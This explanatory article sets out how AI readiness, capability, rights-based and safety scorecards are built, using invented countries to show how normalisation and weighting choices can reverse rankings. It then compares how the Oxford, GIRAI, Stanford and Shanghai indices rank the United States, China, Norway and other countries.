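# Why AI readiness and AI safety scorecards can rank the same actor oppositely

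## How an AI scorecard is built

An AI scorecard is a published assessment that reduces many facts about a country or an AI developer to a single score, grade or rank. Most scorecards are composite indices, which combine several indicators into one number. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country has a binding AI law or how many broadband subscriptions it has per 100 people. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven national indices and describes how governments and international organisations allocate budgets and design AI strategies around scores that often conflict. The same country or company can rank near the top of one scorecard and far down another, largely because of how publishers turn evidence into a rank.

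### Four families of scorecard

Readiness indices estimate how well placed a government or country is to adopt AI and benefit from it. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index to help governments decide what to do next. The latest edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) assesses 195 governments. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies. It concerns readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it, and the IMF advises readers to use it to find weak spots, not to rank economies.

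Capability indices measure how much AI a country can produce. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) presents Stanford University's index for policymakers, industry and the public, which compares 36 countries on measures such as research, investment and computing power. Tortoise Media, a British news publisher, tracks what it calls the global AI race across 83 countries in its Global AI Index. For companies, the nearest equivalent is a table of their models' test scores.

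Rights-based indices assess how far a country's AI rules and practice protect human rights. The best known is the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which the Global Center on AI Governance started because comparable evidence on the subject was lacking. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe its method in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Its second edition covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. The Center for AI and Digital Policy publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index, which assesses 80 countries using twelve questions about policy and practice.

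The fourth family, company safety ratings, grades AI developers on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, publishes one. SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes another that focuses on how companies manage risk. Both let outsiders compare developers they would otherwise judge mostly on their products.

The families overlap. In *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira (2025) sorted nine indices into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governing it, but put three, including Tortoise's, in both groups. Stanford's tool also has a "Responsible AI" component, though it only counts conference papers.

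### From a question to a rank

The standard guide to building a scorecard is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by statisticians at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. The *Handbook* acknowledges that a composite index resembles a mathematical model, and that building one depends more on the modeller's craft than on agreed scientific rules. An invented country, Corland, shows how the main steps work. It is rich and well connected, and it has regulated AI lightly.

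**Defining the concept.** Suppose an institute wants to know how well placed each country is to use AI productively and safely. This definition combines productivity and safety, which need not go together. Publishers also revise their definitions. Earlier editions of Oxford's index measured a government's readiness to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues replaced this with the extent to which a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and the index grew from about 40 indicators in three pillars to 69 in six. (A pillar is a named group of indicators with its own subtotal; company ratings usually call it a domain.) A country can therefore move up or down between editions even if nothing in the country has changed.

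The institute picks two pillars with two indicators each. It uses broadband subscriptions and research spending to measure capability, and rules on human oversight of AI and the general rule of law to measure safeguards. The OECD handbook advises builders to start from what they want to measure, not from the available data, but this is hard to do. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI, which is surely central to any picture of a country's AI activity, but left it out because the surveys cover too few countries.

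**Collecting evidence.** Statistical offices supply Corland's broadband and research figures, but somebody has to read documents to score its rules on human oversight. For example, in GIRAI's scheme, Adeleke and colleagues give a government guideline 7 points for its type, while the strongest binding instruments earn 12. A guideline gains 1 more point if it applies across all sectors and up to 1 for covering the themes that the index lists. Each government initiative on the same subject adds 2 points, up to a limit of three initiatives. Corland has one guideline, which covers every sector and theme and applies to both public and private bodies, and it runs one training programme for officials. It earns 7 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 11 points out of a possible 22.

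**Normalising.** Nobody can sensibly add subscriptions to percentages of national income, so the institute first puts every indicator on a common scale. The usual method is min-max normalisation:

x' = 100(x − min)/(max − min)

Here x is the country's raw value, min and max are the lowest and highest values in the comparison, and x' is the normalised score, from 0 to 100. Corland has 48 broadband subscriptions per 100 people, in a sample that runs from 3 to 53, so its normalised score is 100 × 45/50 = 90. The score also depends on the other countries. If the highest value rose to 63, Corland's score would drop to 75 even if its own subscription rate stayed the same. The IMF and Stanford both use the lowest and highest values in their samples (the IMF on a scale of 0 to 1). For its policy indicators, GIRAI instead uses the lowest and highest possible points, so Corland's 11 points out of 22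 become 50 regardless of how other countries score.

**Weighting.** The institute must now choose each indicator's stated weight, which is the share of the total score it assigns to that indicator. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this applies to equal weights too, which most composite indices use. Equal weights can also hide an imbalance. If the institute added two more measures of connectivity and still weighted every indicator equally, capability would make up two-thirds of Corland's score instead of half, though nobody had decided that capability matters more. Some publishers ask experts. At Stanford, four senior team members each proposed weights, and Fattorini and colleagues took the median. Users can also set their own weights with sliders on the website. GIRAI gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 10% to civil society's work and 30% to background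 conditions such as the rule of law.

**Aggregating.** The most common way to combine the results is a weighted sum:

S = Σ w_i x'_i

To calculate the score S, multiply each indicator i's normalised value x'_i by its weight w_i and add the results. The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, Corland scores 60.

| Indicator | Corland | Lowest | Highest | Normalised | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
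| Broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 48 | 3 | 53 | 90 | 0.25 | 22.5 |
| Research spending, % of GDP | 3.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 70 | 0.25 | 17.5 |
| Rules on human oversight of AI, points | 11 | 0 | 22 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| Rule of law, expert score | −0.8 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | | | | | 1.00 | **60** |

A weighted sum allows compensation, which means a high score on one item makes up for a low score on another. Corland's high broadband score offsets its low score for courts, point for point. A reader who sees only the 60 cannot tell Corland from a country that scored 60 on everything.

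**Ranking.** Finally, the institute sorts the countries by S. The ranks don't show the distances between scores, so a two-point gap may mean a difference of one place where few countries have similar scores and ten places where many do. The OECD handbook therefore tells builders to recalculate the index with other defensible choices at each step, and to publish bounds on the ranks along with the ranks.

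### Reversal and correlation

A rank reversal occurs when two scorecards, or two versions of the same scorecard, put a pair of actors in opposite order. Correlation describes how two sets of scores relate across the whole list. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

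Two indices can correlate well and still disagree about which of two countries ranks higher. Suppose one index ranks five countries A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, D, C, E. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, yet the indices rank two of the ten possible pairs in opposite orders.

The same holds for real indices. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF's index and the previous edition of Oxford's, the closest match among the seven. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve) with correlation r, the expected share of reversed pairs is arccos(r)/π. At 0.93 this is about 12%, or nearly 600 of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred countries form. This is a rough guide because real index scores are less regular than a bell curve. Many of the reversed pairs would also be countries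 with nearly equal scores, so their order would mean little. At the other extreme, Levy Yeyati found a correlation of −0.44 between Stanford's tool and the first edition of GIRAI. By the same formula, about 65% of pairs would be reversed and about a third would still agree.

Two indices can agree well overall and still rank a particular country or company very differently. If a country ranks 5th on one index and 40th on another that covers the same countries, at least 35 countries that ranked below it on the first index rank above it on the second.

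### Two sources of disagreement

Some indices rank the same country differently because their publishers set out to measure different things. Stanford's tool counts the notable AI models a country produces, among many other things, while GIRAI checks for laws, oversight and public participation. A country can produce many notable models and still have little law, oversight or public participation around AI, so the two indices can rank it differently without either being wrong, and averaging them would hide the difference.

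Other disagreements arise because publishers try to measure the same thing in different ways. In these cases, at least one of the scores measures it poorly. Levy Yeyati offers some evidence that this happens often. Across six indices with a component for innovation and research, the average correlation between those components was only 58%. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that differences in country coverage, publication dates and types of data account for some of the disagreement.

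The 58% probably overstates the role of method, because components with similar names can have different contents. The IMF places research spending in its innovation and economic integration dimension, alongside tariffs and the free movement of capital. Stanford's research pillar contains publications, patents and AI models. Whether the two measure the same thing is debatable. In practice, the choice of indicators often determines what an index measures, whatever its title, so the two sources of disagreement overlap.

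### Changing only the weights

Changing only the weights can reverse a ranking, even when the question, indicators, evidence and scaling stay the same. Corland's normalised scores average 80 for capability and 40 for safeguards. Vessia, a second invented country with slower networks and better laws, scores 50 for capability and 65 for safeguards.

| Weight on capability / safeguards | Corland | Vessia | Leader |
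|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 60.0 | 57.5 | Corland |
| 45% / 55% | 58.0 | 58.25 | Vessia |
| 30% / 70% | 52.0 | 60.5 | Vessia |

If w is the weight on capability, the two countries tie when 80w + 40(1 − w) = 50w + 65(1 − w), which gives w = 25/55, or about 45.5%. Corland leads at higher weights and Vessia at lower ones. Lowering the capability weight from 50% to 45% therefore changes the winner, and it would be hard to justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

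Changing the weights can reverse the ranking only because Corland leads on capability and Vessia leads on safeguards. If Corland led on both pillars, it would rank first under any weights. Corland wins by 30 points on an index that measures only capability (w = 1), and Vessia wins by 25 on one that measures only safeguards (w = 0).

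## How far national AI rankings disagree

The Government AI Readiness Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) are worth comparing because they come from different families and both cover well over a hundred countries. The readiness index (Iida et al.) ranks the United States first of 195 in its January 2026 version, which replaced an incorrect one from December 2025. The second edition of GIRAI (Adeleke et al.) ranks the country 27th of 135.

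### Readiness and rights side by side

| Country | Oxford readiness rank, 2025 | GIRAI rank, 2026 | Places gained or lost on GIRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 27 | −26 |
| South Korea | 5 | 37 | −32 |
| Singapore | 7 | 40 | −33 |
| China | 8 | 42 | −34 |
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 67 | −52 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 55 | −36 |
| Norway | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Slovenia | 36 | 8 | +28 |
| Latvia | 51 | 9 | +42 |
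| France | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Saudi Arabia and Latvia are the most extreme pair in the table, with Saudi Arabia 36 places ahead for readiness and 58 places behind on GIRAI. Some countries outside the table shift even further between the two rankings, such as Kyrgyzstan, which is 119th for readiness and 31st on GIRAI. The Global Center on AI Governance's press release for the new edition, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives Kyrgyzstan 51.64 points out of 100 and the United States 53.34, while Oxford's index ranks them 118 places apart.

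Raw ranks exaggerate some of these gaps. GIRAI leaves out several countries that do well on Oxford's index, including Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Taiwan. Slovenia is 36th on Oxford's full list but 30th among the countries that both indices cover, so its real gain is 22 places, not 28. A country can also have a middling rank on GIRAI and a fairly good score. China's 43.58 points are well above the global average of about 35, and Australia, in 23rd place, is only three points ahead of the United States. Still, when Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the index with similar methods and dropped the most extreme results, the United States stayed between 21st and 33rd.

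For China, the gap may be larger than the table shows. Iida and colleagues think their index probably understates China's AI readiness, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. They expect China would rank higher than 8th with complete information.

France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany, in the last four rows, are in the top seven of both indices, so a country can evidently do well on both readiness and rights. High readiness in itself therefore doesn't explain why the United States and Singapore rank lower on GIRAI.

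The low American rank is also recent. In the first edition of GIRAI, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) put the United States fifth, behind the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The Center revised its framework and measurements between the two editions, so changes in American policy may explain only part of the fall. But the United States also fell in another rights-based index, the AI and Democratic Values Index, whose 2026 edition sorts 90 countries into five tiers. According to Marc Rotenberg, who founded the organisation that publishes the index, this edition downgraded the United States to the third tier and put Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in the first. The two indices disagree about some other countries. The AI and Democratic Values Index puts Canada and Japan in the first tier and France and Germany in the second, while GIRAI ranks Canada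 and Japan about 20 places below France and Germany.

### Why the leaders agree so little

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), turns the agreement between two rankings into one number. Like the correlations described earlier, it runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. The table below ranks the top ten countries in Oxford's index from 1 to 10, first by their order in that index and then by their relative order on GIRAI.

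| Country | Place on Oxford | Place on GIRAI | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| Germany | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Singapore | 7 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| China | 8 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Australia | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Norway | 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| **Total** | | | | **152** |

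So ρ = 1 − (6 × 152)/(10 × 99), or about 0.08. The two indices put 20 of the 45 possible pairs of countries in opposite orders, and random shuffling would reverse 22.5 on average. For these ten countries, the order on one index is almost no help in predicting the order on the other.

A correlation from ten countries is fragile, however. The United States and Norway account for 117 of the 152 points in the last column, and the correlation among the other eight is 0.71. Starting from GIRAI's top ten instead of Oxford's gives a correlation of 0.31.

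Larger samples give more stable results, so the next table starts with the same ten countries and adds more in the order of Oxford's list, skipping any that GIRAI does not cover.

| Countries compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| Oxford's top 10 | 0.08 |
| Top 20 | 0.13 |
| Top 30 | 0.11 |
| Top 50 | 0.41 |
| All 133 in both indices | 0.87 |

The two indices agree strongly over the full list. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.87 implies that they rank only about one in six pairs of countries in opposite orders.

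Some of the drop among the leaders is simple arithmetic. The full list runs from Norway and the United States down to Afghanistan and South Sudan. Rich countries with working institutions do better than very poor or war-torn ones on both indices, and these large differences produce most of the agreement. Among the leaders, the large differences are gone. What remains are smaller ones, on which the two indices need not agree. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula estimates its effect:

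r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

In this formula, r is the correlation across all countries, k is the spread of scores among the selected countries divided by the spread among all countries, and r' is the expected correlation among the selected countries. If Oxford's scores followed a bell curve, k would be about 0.48 for the top 30 of 133 countries. With r at 0.87, the formula gives an r' of about 0.65, but the actual correlation is 0.11. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so 0.65 is only a rough estimate, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Range restriction explains part of the disagreement among leaders, probably less than half.

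Much of the rest is regional. Of the 20 countries Oxford ranks highest among those GIRAI also covers, nine are European, and GIRAI ranks all nine in its top 20. Of the other eleven, Brazil is 11th on GIRAI and the rest are 23rd or lower. Those ten include Canada, Australia and Japan as well as China and the Gulf states, so the division isn't just between democracies and autocracies.

Range restriction may also have affected the correlation of −0.44 that Levy Yeyati found between Stanford's AI vibrancy index and the first edition of GIRAI, because Stanford's index covers only 36 countries. A comparison that included the world's poorest countries might well have given a higher correlation, perhaps a positive one.

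Whether 0.08 or 0.87 is the more relevant measure of agreement depends on the question being asked. A development agency looking for countries that lack the basics would get much the same list from either index, but someone asking whether the United States or Norway is the better model for AI policy would get opposite answers.

### One publisher, two rankings

In 2020, Oxford Insights measured both AI readiness and responsible use in the same report. It compiled the readiness index with Canada's International Development Research Centre, and the report's Responsible Use Sub-Index covered 34 countries. The news site Biometric Update describes the sub-index as nine indicators in four groups: inclusivity, accountability, privacy and transparency.

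In the 2020 AI Readiness Index, the United States ranked first for readiness and 24th for responsible use, according to Global Government Forum's *USA tops AI readiness index* (2020). The United Kingdom ranked 2nd and 22nd. China ranked 19th for readiness, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published*, and last of the 34 countries ranked for responsible use. Estonia ranked first for responsible use, followed by Norway, Luxembourg, Finland and Sweden. Computer Weekly's *UK and US marked down on responsible AI* reported the index publishers' warning that some of the most advanced countries in AI were not prioritising responsible use.

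The readiness index covered many more countries than the responsible-use sub-index, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but reversals can still be counted. All 23 countries that ranked above the United States on responsible use ranked below it on readiness. The same is true of the 21 countries above the United Kingdom. At most 18 countries ranked above China on readiness, so at least 15 of the 33 that ranked above it on responsible use ranked below it on readiness.

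This case weakens one explanation for the disagreement between Oxford's index and GIRAI, that their publishers favor different countries. A single publisher, in a single report, ranked the same countries very differently when it changed what it was measuring. The case does not show that the nine indicators measured responsible use well. The readiness ranking also did not measure how much governments did with AI. Digital Watch notes that the report describes China as making better use of its capabilities than many countries with higher readiness scores.

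### Rankings of "governance"

If the question matters this much, indices that share a subject should agree more closely. For AI governance, they often don't.

Stanford's capability index, a useful baseline, ranked the United States first in November 2024, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Fattorini and colleagues have since extended its data through 2024. A reader might expect an AI governance index to resemble GIRAI more than Stanford's ranking.

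In July 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai released its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, which covers 40 economies. The index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The United States came first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4, far above the average of 39.3. The table shows the scores of the eight countries in the index's top two tiers alongside their ranks on the other two indices.

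| Country | Shanghai governance score | Oxford rank | GIRAI rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.5 | 1 | 27 |
| China | 71.4 | 8 | 42 |
| France | 57.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Canada | 53.3 | 12 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 52.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Germany | 49.2 | 6 | 6 |
| India | 48.0 | 27 | 46 |
| Japan | 45.2 | 14 | 24 |

For these eight countries, the Shanghai index has a Spearman's ρ of 0.71 with Oxford's readiness index and −0.10 with GIRAI. Neither figure is precise, because the sample is small and includes only leading countries. Still, the Shanghai index ranks them much more like Oxford's index does than like GIRAI does, even though the Shanghai index and GIRAI are both about governance.

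Removing the capability dimension, on which the United States scores 95.9, would not bring the Shanghai index into line with GIRAI. The Center's full report in Chinese, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), also gives scores for responsibility alone. France leads with 79.7, followed by China with 78.0 and the United States with 77.2. China therefore ranks second of 40 for responsibility on the Shanghai index but 42nd of 135 on GIRAI, 15 places behind the United States. On inclusiveness, which covers areas such as open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and digital aid to poorer countries, China is first with 75.1 and the United States scores 60.4.

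*Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), a China Daily article that the Center reposted, describes the Center as backed by China's central government and Shanghai's municipal government. The Center's report also presents its results as evidence for a Chinese approach to AI governance. These are reasons to look hard at China's score, though sympathy for China would hardly explain why the United States came first. Publishers also do not always favour their own countries. GIRAI comes from a South African organisation but ranks South Africa 77th, 12 places lower than Oxford does.

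An older Chinese index gave similar results for the top countries. The first edition of the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE), which Chinese research institutes released in 2024, covered 14 countries. The news item *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance* reports that the United States scored just above 70 and China came second with 68.5. The 2025 edition covers 40 countries and uses 43 indicators. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) explains that it sorts countries into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers". Countries that publish information about their AI governance score markedly higher. According to the Shanghai report, a country's level of AI development is one of AGILE's four main parts, so AGILE, like the Shanghai index, counts capability as part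 of governance.

Oxford's readiness index also has a pillar called Governance, whose score is one of the Shanghai index's 37 indicators. The pillar ranks countries very differently from the full readiness index. The United States drops from first to 27th of 195, and Ireland leads. GIRAI also ranks the United States 27th, but the two rankings differ widely for some other countries. Saudi Arabia is 6th on Oxford's Governance pillar and 67th on GIRAI, and China is 10th and 42nd. Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates tie on the pillar with 72.50 points but are 47 places apart on GIRAI.

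## What the indicators count

Two indices can rank two countries in opposite orders because they cover different subjects or measure the same subject differently. This can also happen when the same fact raises a country's score in one index and lowers it in the other, or when one index uses totals and the other uses amounts per person.

### Different subjects

Oxford's readiness index has six pillars. GIRAI has five dimensions: diversity and inclusion, ethics and sustainability, work and skills, safety and trust, and government use of AI. It assesses each one under three pillars. The AI policy pillar has 17 indicators, the civil society engagement pillar has five, and the enabling conditions pillar, which covers background facts about a country, has 15. A further indicator records government misuse of AI.

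| Oxford pillar | What it covers | Nearest equivalent in GIRAI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | Points for policy documents |
| Governance | Principles, public-sector structures, regulatory compliance | The AI Policy pillar |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, networks, data | Affordable devices, data exchange systems |
| Public Sector Adoption | Testing and scaling AI in government | Rules for government use of AI |
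| Development and Diffusion | AI companies, research, skilled people | AI literacy and retraining only |
| Resilience | Social, economic, environmental and security risks | Labour protections, cybersecurity, environmental rules |

GIRAI has no indicator for computing power, investment, research output or the size of the AI industry. Oxford has no pillar for civil society, although Iida and colleagues write that their measures also capture whether governments uphold rights and freedoms.

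Oxford's pillar scores show how much a country's rank depends on scope. On a simple average of the six pillars, the United States comes first with 87.7 points, almost five ahead of France. If the average leaves out the AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar, which have no real counterpart in GIRAI, the United States falls to sixth with 86.5. Denmark then leads with 90.4, followed by France, Estonia (21st on the full index), South Korea and the Netherlands. The American lead in readiness therefore depends on industry and computing power. But sixth is still well above 27th, the country's rank in GIRAI, so scope explains only part of the gap.

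### Three measures of governance

Stanford's tool also has a sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement, so three publishers have scored roughly the same subject.

| Index | What it counts | United States | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's governance sub-index, 2023 data | A national strategy, AI laws passed, mentions of AI in parliament, social media discussion | 1st of 36 | In the top ten |
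| Oxford's Governance pillar | Principles, public-sector structures, regulatory compliance | 27th of 195 | 6th |
| GIRAI, whole index | Policy documents, programmes, civil society's work, background conditions | 27th of 135 | 67th |

Stanford's tool mostly measures activity. Fattorini and colleagues credit the United States with 23 AI-related laws between 2017 and 2023, and each law counts once, whether it funds AI research or restricts facial recognition. The tool's Responsible AI pillar has the same weakness because it counts conference papers. The United States submitted the most, but it also has a very large number of researchers. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that these counts do not fully represent responsible AI, and they gave the pillar a low weight.

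Oxford's Governance pillar has the more surprising order, with Saudi Arabia at 93.21, China at 91.14 and the United States at 82.50. The report's tables give only pillar scores, so they do not show which indicators are responsible. However, six countries (Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates) score exactly 72.50, and another four (Benin, Indonesia, Pakistan and Zambia) score exactly 61.25. Ties to two decimal places would be rare if most of the indicators were continuous measurements, so the pillar probably relies heavily on indicators with only a few possible values, such as whether a country has published ethics principles. If so, one or two answers could account for the eleven-point gap between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

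The pillar's definition also helps explain the order. It covers whether a government has clear principles, promotes them through its own practices and structures, and maintains an environment in which organisations can comply with regulation. A centralised state can do all this without independent courts or a free press. The definition mentions protecting people's rights, but a government can publish a principle about rights more easily than it can let citizens enforce one. Iida and colleagues describe American policy as moving from ethical safeguards towards competitiveness, which fits the lower American score.

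GIRAI's enabling conditions include five measures of whether citizens can hold a government to account: egalitarian democracy, the rule of law, labour rights, access to public information, and the power of civil society to check the state. Under the index's formula, these measures make up about 12% of the score before any deduction for misuse. That is enough to separate Saudi Arabia from Norway by several points, but the rest of the difference must come from elsewhere.

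A country's rules on AI safety and security count for 3% of its GIRAI score, as does the share of its electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. When Adeleke and colleagues removed one indicator at a time, dropping low-carbon electricity changed the ranking most. Those changes added up to only 34 places across all 135 countries, so removing any single indicator barely changes the ranking. Still, electricity generation is at most indirectly related to how responsibly a country governs AI, and a high GIRAI rank isn't good evidence of safe AI.

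The way an index measures countries can also favour the one with less AI. Kyrgyzstan ranks 31st on GIRAI, but on the Oxford index it scores only 16 out of 100 for policy capacity and 31 for governance. Both indices give credit for AI policy, so covering different subjects can't be the only reason they disagree about Kyrgyzstan.

### How GIRAI scores a policy

The AI Policy pillar has the largest share of the GIRAI score, and each of its 17 indicators is worth up to 22 points.

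| What earns points | Maximum | Share of the 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 55% |
| Applying across all sectors | 1 | 5% |
| Consulting stakeholders | 1 | 5% |
| Operationalisation: arrangements for carrying the policy out | 1 | 5% |
| Covering the listed themes | 1 | 5% |
| Government initiatives, 2 points each | 6 | 27% |

Suppose a country passes a binding law on human oversight of AI. The law applies to every sector and to both public and private bodies, followed a public consultation, and covers all the themes on the list. The country earns 12 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 15 points, or 68 out of 100 after normalisation, even if it has no body to enforce the law, no arrangements to monitor it, and no related programmes. A second country has no law or strategy on human oversight but runs three programmes to put it into practice. It earns 6 points, or 27 out of 100.

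The scheme also makes little distinction between binding and non-binding documents. A non-binding national strategy earns 10 points for its type, only two fewer than a binding law. For a strategy, the operationalisation point is split equally between an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring, so setting aside money is worth a quarter of a point, or about 1 out of 100.

A second document can lower a country's score even when it would be hard to argue that the document made governance worse. When researchers record two frameworks for an indicator, GIRAI averages their scores, because Adeleke and colleagues treat the frameworks as complementary. Suppose the first country also issues a guideline. Even if the guideline earns the maximum of 9 points, the average falls from 15 to 12, and the country drops from 68 to 55 out of 100 unless it also starts new initiatives.

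A rights-based index can give credit for laws whether or not they are carried out, much as a readiness index can for strategies. Adeleke and colleagues say that GIRAI records whether governance measures exist and what they contain, not whether they work. The second edition covers implementation more than the first did, and it counts up to three government actions per subject instead of one. But researchers count initiatives without grading them, so a short training course can earn the same 2 points as a new institution.

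GIRAI assesses documents from national or federal governments, but in some cases it accepts the European Union's AI Act as equivalent to a national law, so one regulation can earn points for many member states. This probably helps Latvia and Slovenia, both in GIRAI's top ten. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, earns the United States no points because a state passed it, even though many of the companies that build such models are based there. EU law can't fully explain Europe's lead, since two non-members, Norway and the United Kingdom, also rank in the top seven.

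### The same fact with opposite signs

The same use of AI can raise a country's score on one index and lower it on another. Oxford's Public Sector Adoption pillar rewards governments that test AI and expand what works. GIRAI lowers a country's final score by up to 10% for documented uses classed as unacceptable, including biometric surveillance, social scoring and discriminatory public services. Researchers found at least one such use in 35 of the 135 countries. A nationwide police rollout of facial recognition could count as successful adoption in Oxford's index and as misuse in GIRAI.

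The contrast is clearer for military AI. Iida and colleagues list Ukraine's work on AI for drone warfare among the region's main readiness developments of 2025, while GIRAI's list of unacceptable uses includes AI weapons and the use of AI in armed conflict. Being mentioned in a report does not necessarily raise a country's index score, and neither index accounts for the reasons a country under attack has to develop military AI. Still, the two publishers have different views of what a government should do with AI.

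Public criticism of AI can also raise one score and lower another. Stanford's tool includes the tone of social media discussion, measured as positive mentions of AI minus negative ones, so more negative mentions lower a country's score. GIRAI gives credit when civil society groups campaign for rights or identify new risks. A national campaign against biased welfare algorithms could therefore lower a country's vibrancy score and raise its responsible AI score. The drop in vibrancy would be small because tone carries only about 2% of the weight in Stanford's ranking.

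A government that hides its AI systems may lose points for adoption on one index and avoid a deduction for misuse on GIRAI. China scores just 49.02 for public sector adoption, and the lack of public information about its government's AI probably lowers that score. GIRAI's researchers need public evidence before they can record a misuse.

### Totals and amounts per person

Most facts about a country's AI industry can be expressed as a total or as an amount per person, and the choice often decides who leads. The United States produced 61 notable AI models in 2023 and China produced 15. With about 335 million people, the United States had 0.18 models per million. Now suppose that Vessia, the invented country from earlier, has 5 million people and produced two models, or 0.4 per million. If Vessia has the highest rate and the lowest country has none, min-max normalisation gives these scores:

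| Measure | United States | Vessia |
|---|---|---|
| Total models | 100 | 3 |
| Models per million people | 46 | 100 |

Stanford's tool lets users switch between the two views. Fattorini and colleagues report these leaders for 2023:

| Rank | By totals | Score | Per person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 70.06 | Luxembourg | 46.84 |
| 2 | China | 40.17 | Singapore | 43.72 |
| 3 | United Kingdom | 27.21 | United States | 27.29 |

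Singapore ranks tenth by totals, with less than half of China's score. India ranks fourth by totals, but Fattorini and colleagues do not single out either India or China for doing well per person. A later edition, reported in NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*, uses totals again and gives the United States 78.6, China 36.95 and India 21.59.

More than two-thirds of the weight in the ranking by totals falls on quantities that tend to be higher in larger countries, such as papers, patents, investment and supercomputers. Other indicators are rates on which a small country can lead, such as internet speed or the share of workers with AI skills. Even without adjustment for population, Luxembourg comes third in the tool's economic sub-index. It scores 26.25 to China's 27.09, largely because it is in the top three for hiring, concentration and net migration of AI talent.

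Newer data show the same pattern for individual measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the United States has the most AI talent, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person. It also reports that China leads in AI patents, but South Korea leads in patents per person. The gap is especially wide for use. Etzioni's *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise* notes that 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th at 28.3%, although it attracted 23 times as much private AI investment as China that year.

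Totals are better for judging which countries can shape the technology or build the most powerful systems. Per-person figures are better for judging how far AI has entered ordinary life and work, and they prevent readers from mistaking the effects of a large population for those of good policy. Neither suits laws very well, and GIRAI gives a law the same points whether it protects two million people or a billion.

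### What the indices share

Readiness and rights-based indices also use some of the same evidence, which makes their rankings more alike. GIRAI takes its rule of law score from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a set of country scores developed at the World Bank. It also uses the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, the World Bank's data on digital government, and an index of mobile connectivity. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition of Oxford's index drew on all four sources and on GIRAI. Oxford has since rebuilt its framework, so its current sources may differ.

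Shared sources alone probably explain little of the strong agreement across the full list of countries. Suppose two indices each give a share a of their weight to the same input, while everything else in them is unrelated and equally variable. The correlation between them would be:

r = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

Inputs from these four sources make up about 10% of GIRAI's score. If they made up the same share of Oxford's, the correlation (r) between the two indices would be only about 0.01. The indices would need to share half their weight for r to reach 0.5.

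Shared causes matter more. Levy Yeyati tested how well a country's income per person and whether it is in Latin America or the Caribbean predict its index scores. Together, the two factors explained 39% of the variation in an earlier edition of Oxford's index and 36% in GIRAI's first edition. If they affected both indices in the same way and nothing else linked the indices, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be about 0.38. Other shared causes, such as capable public administration, presumably raise it further.

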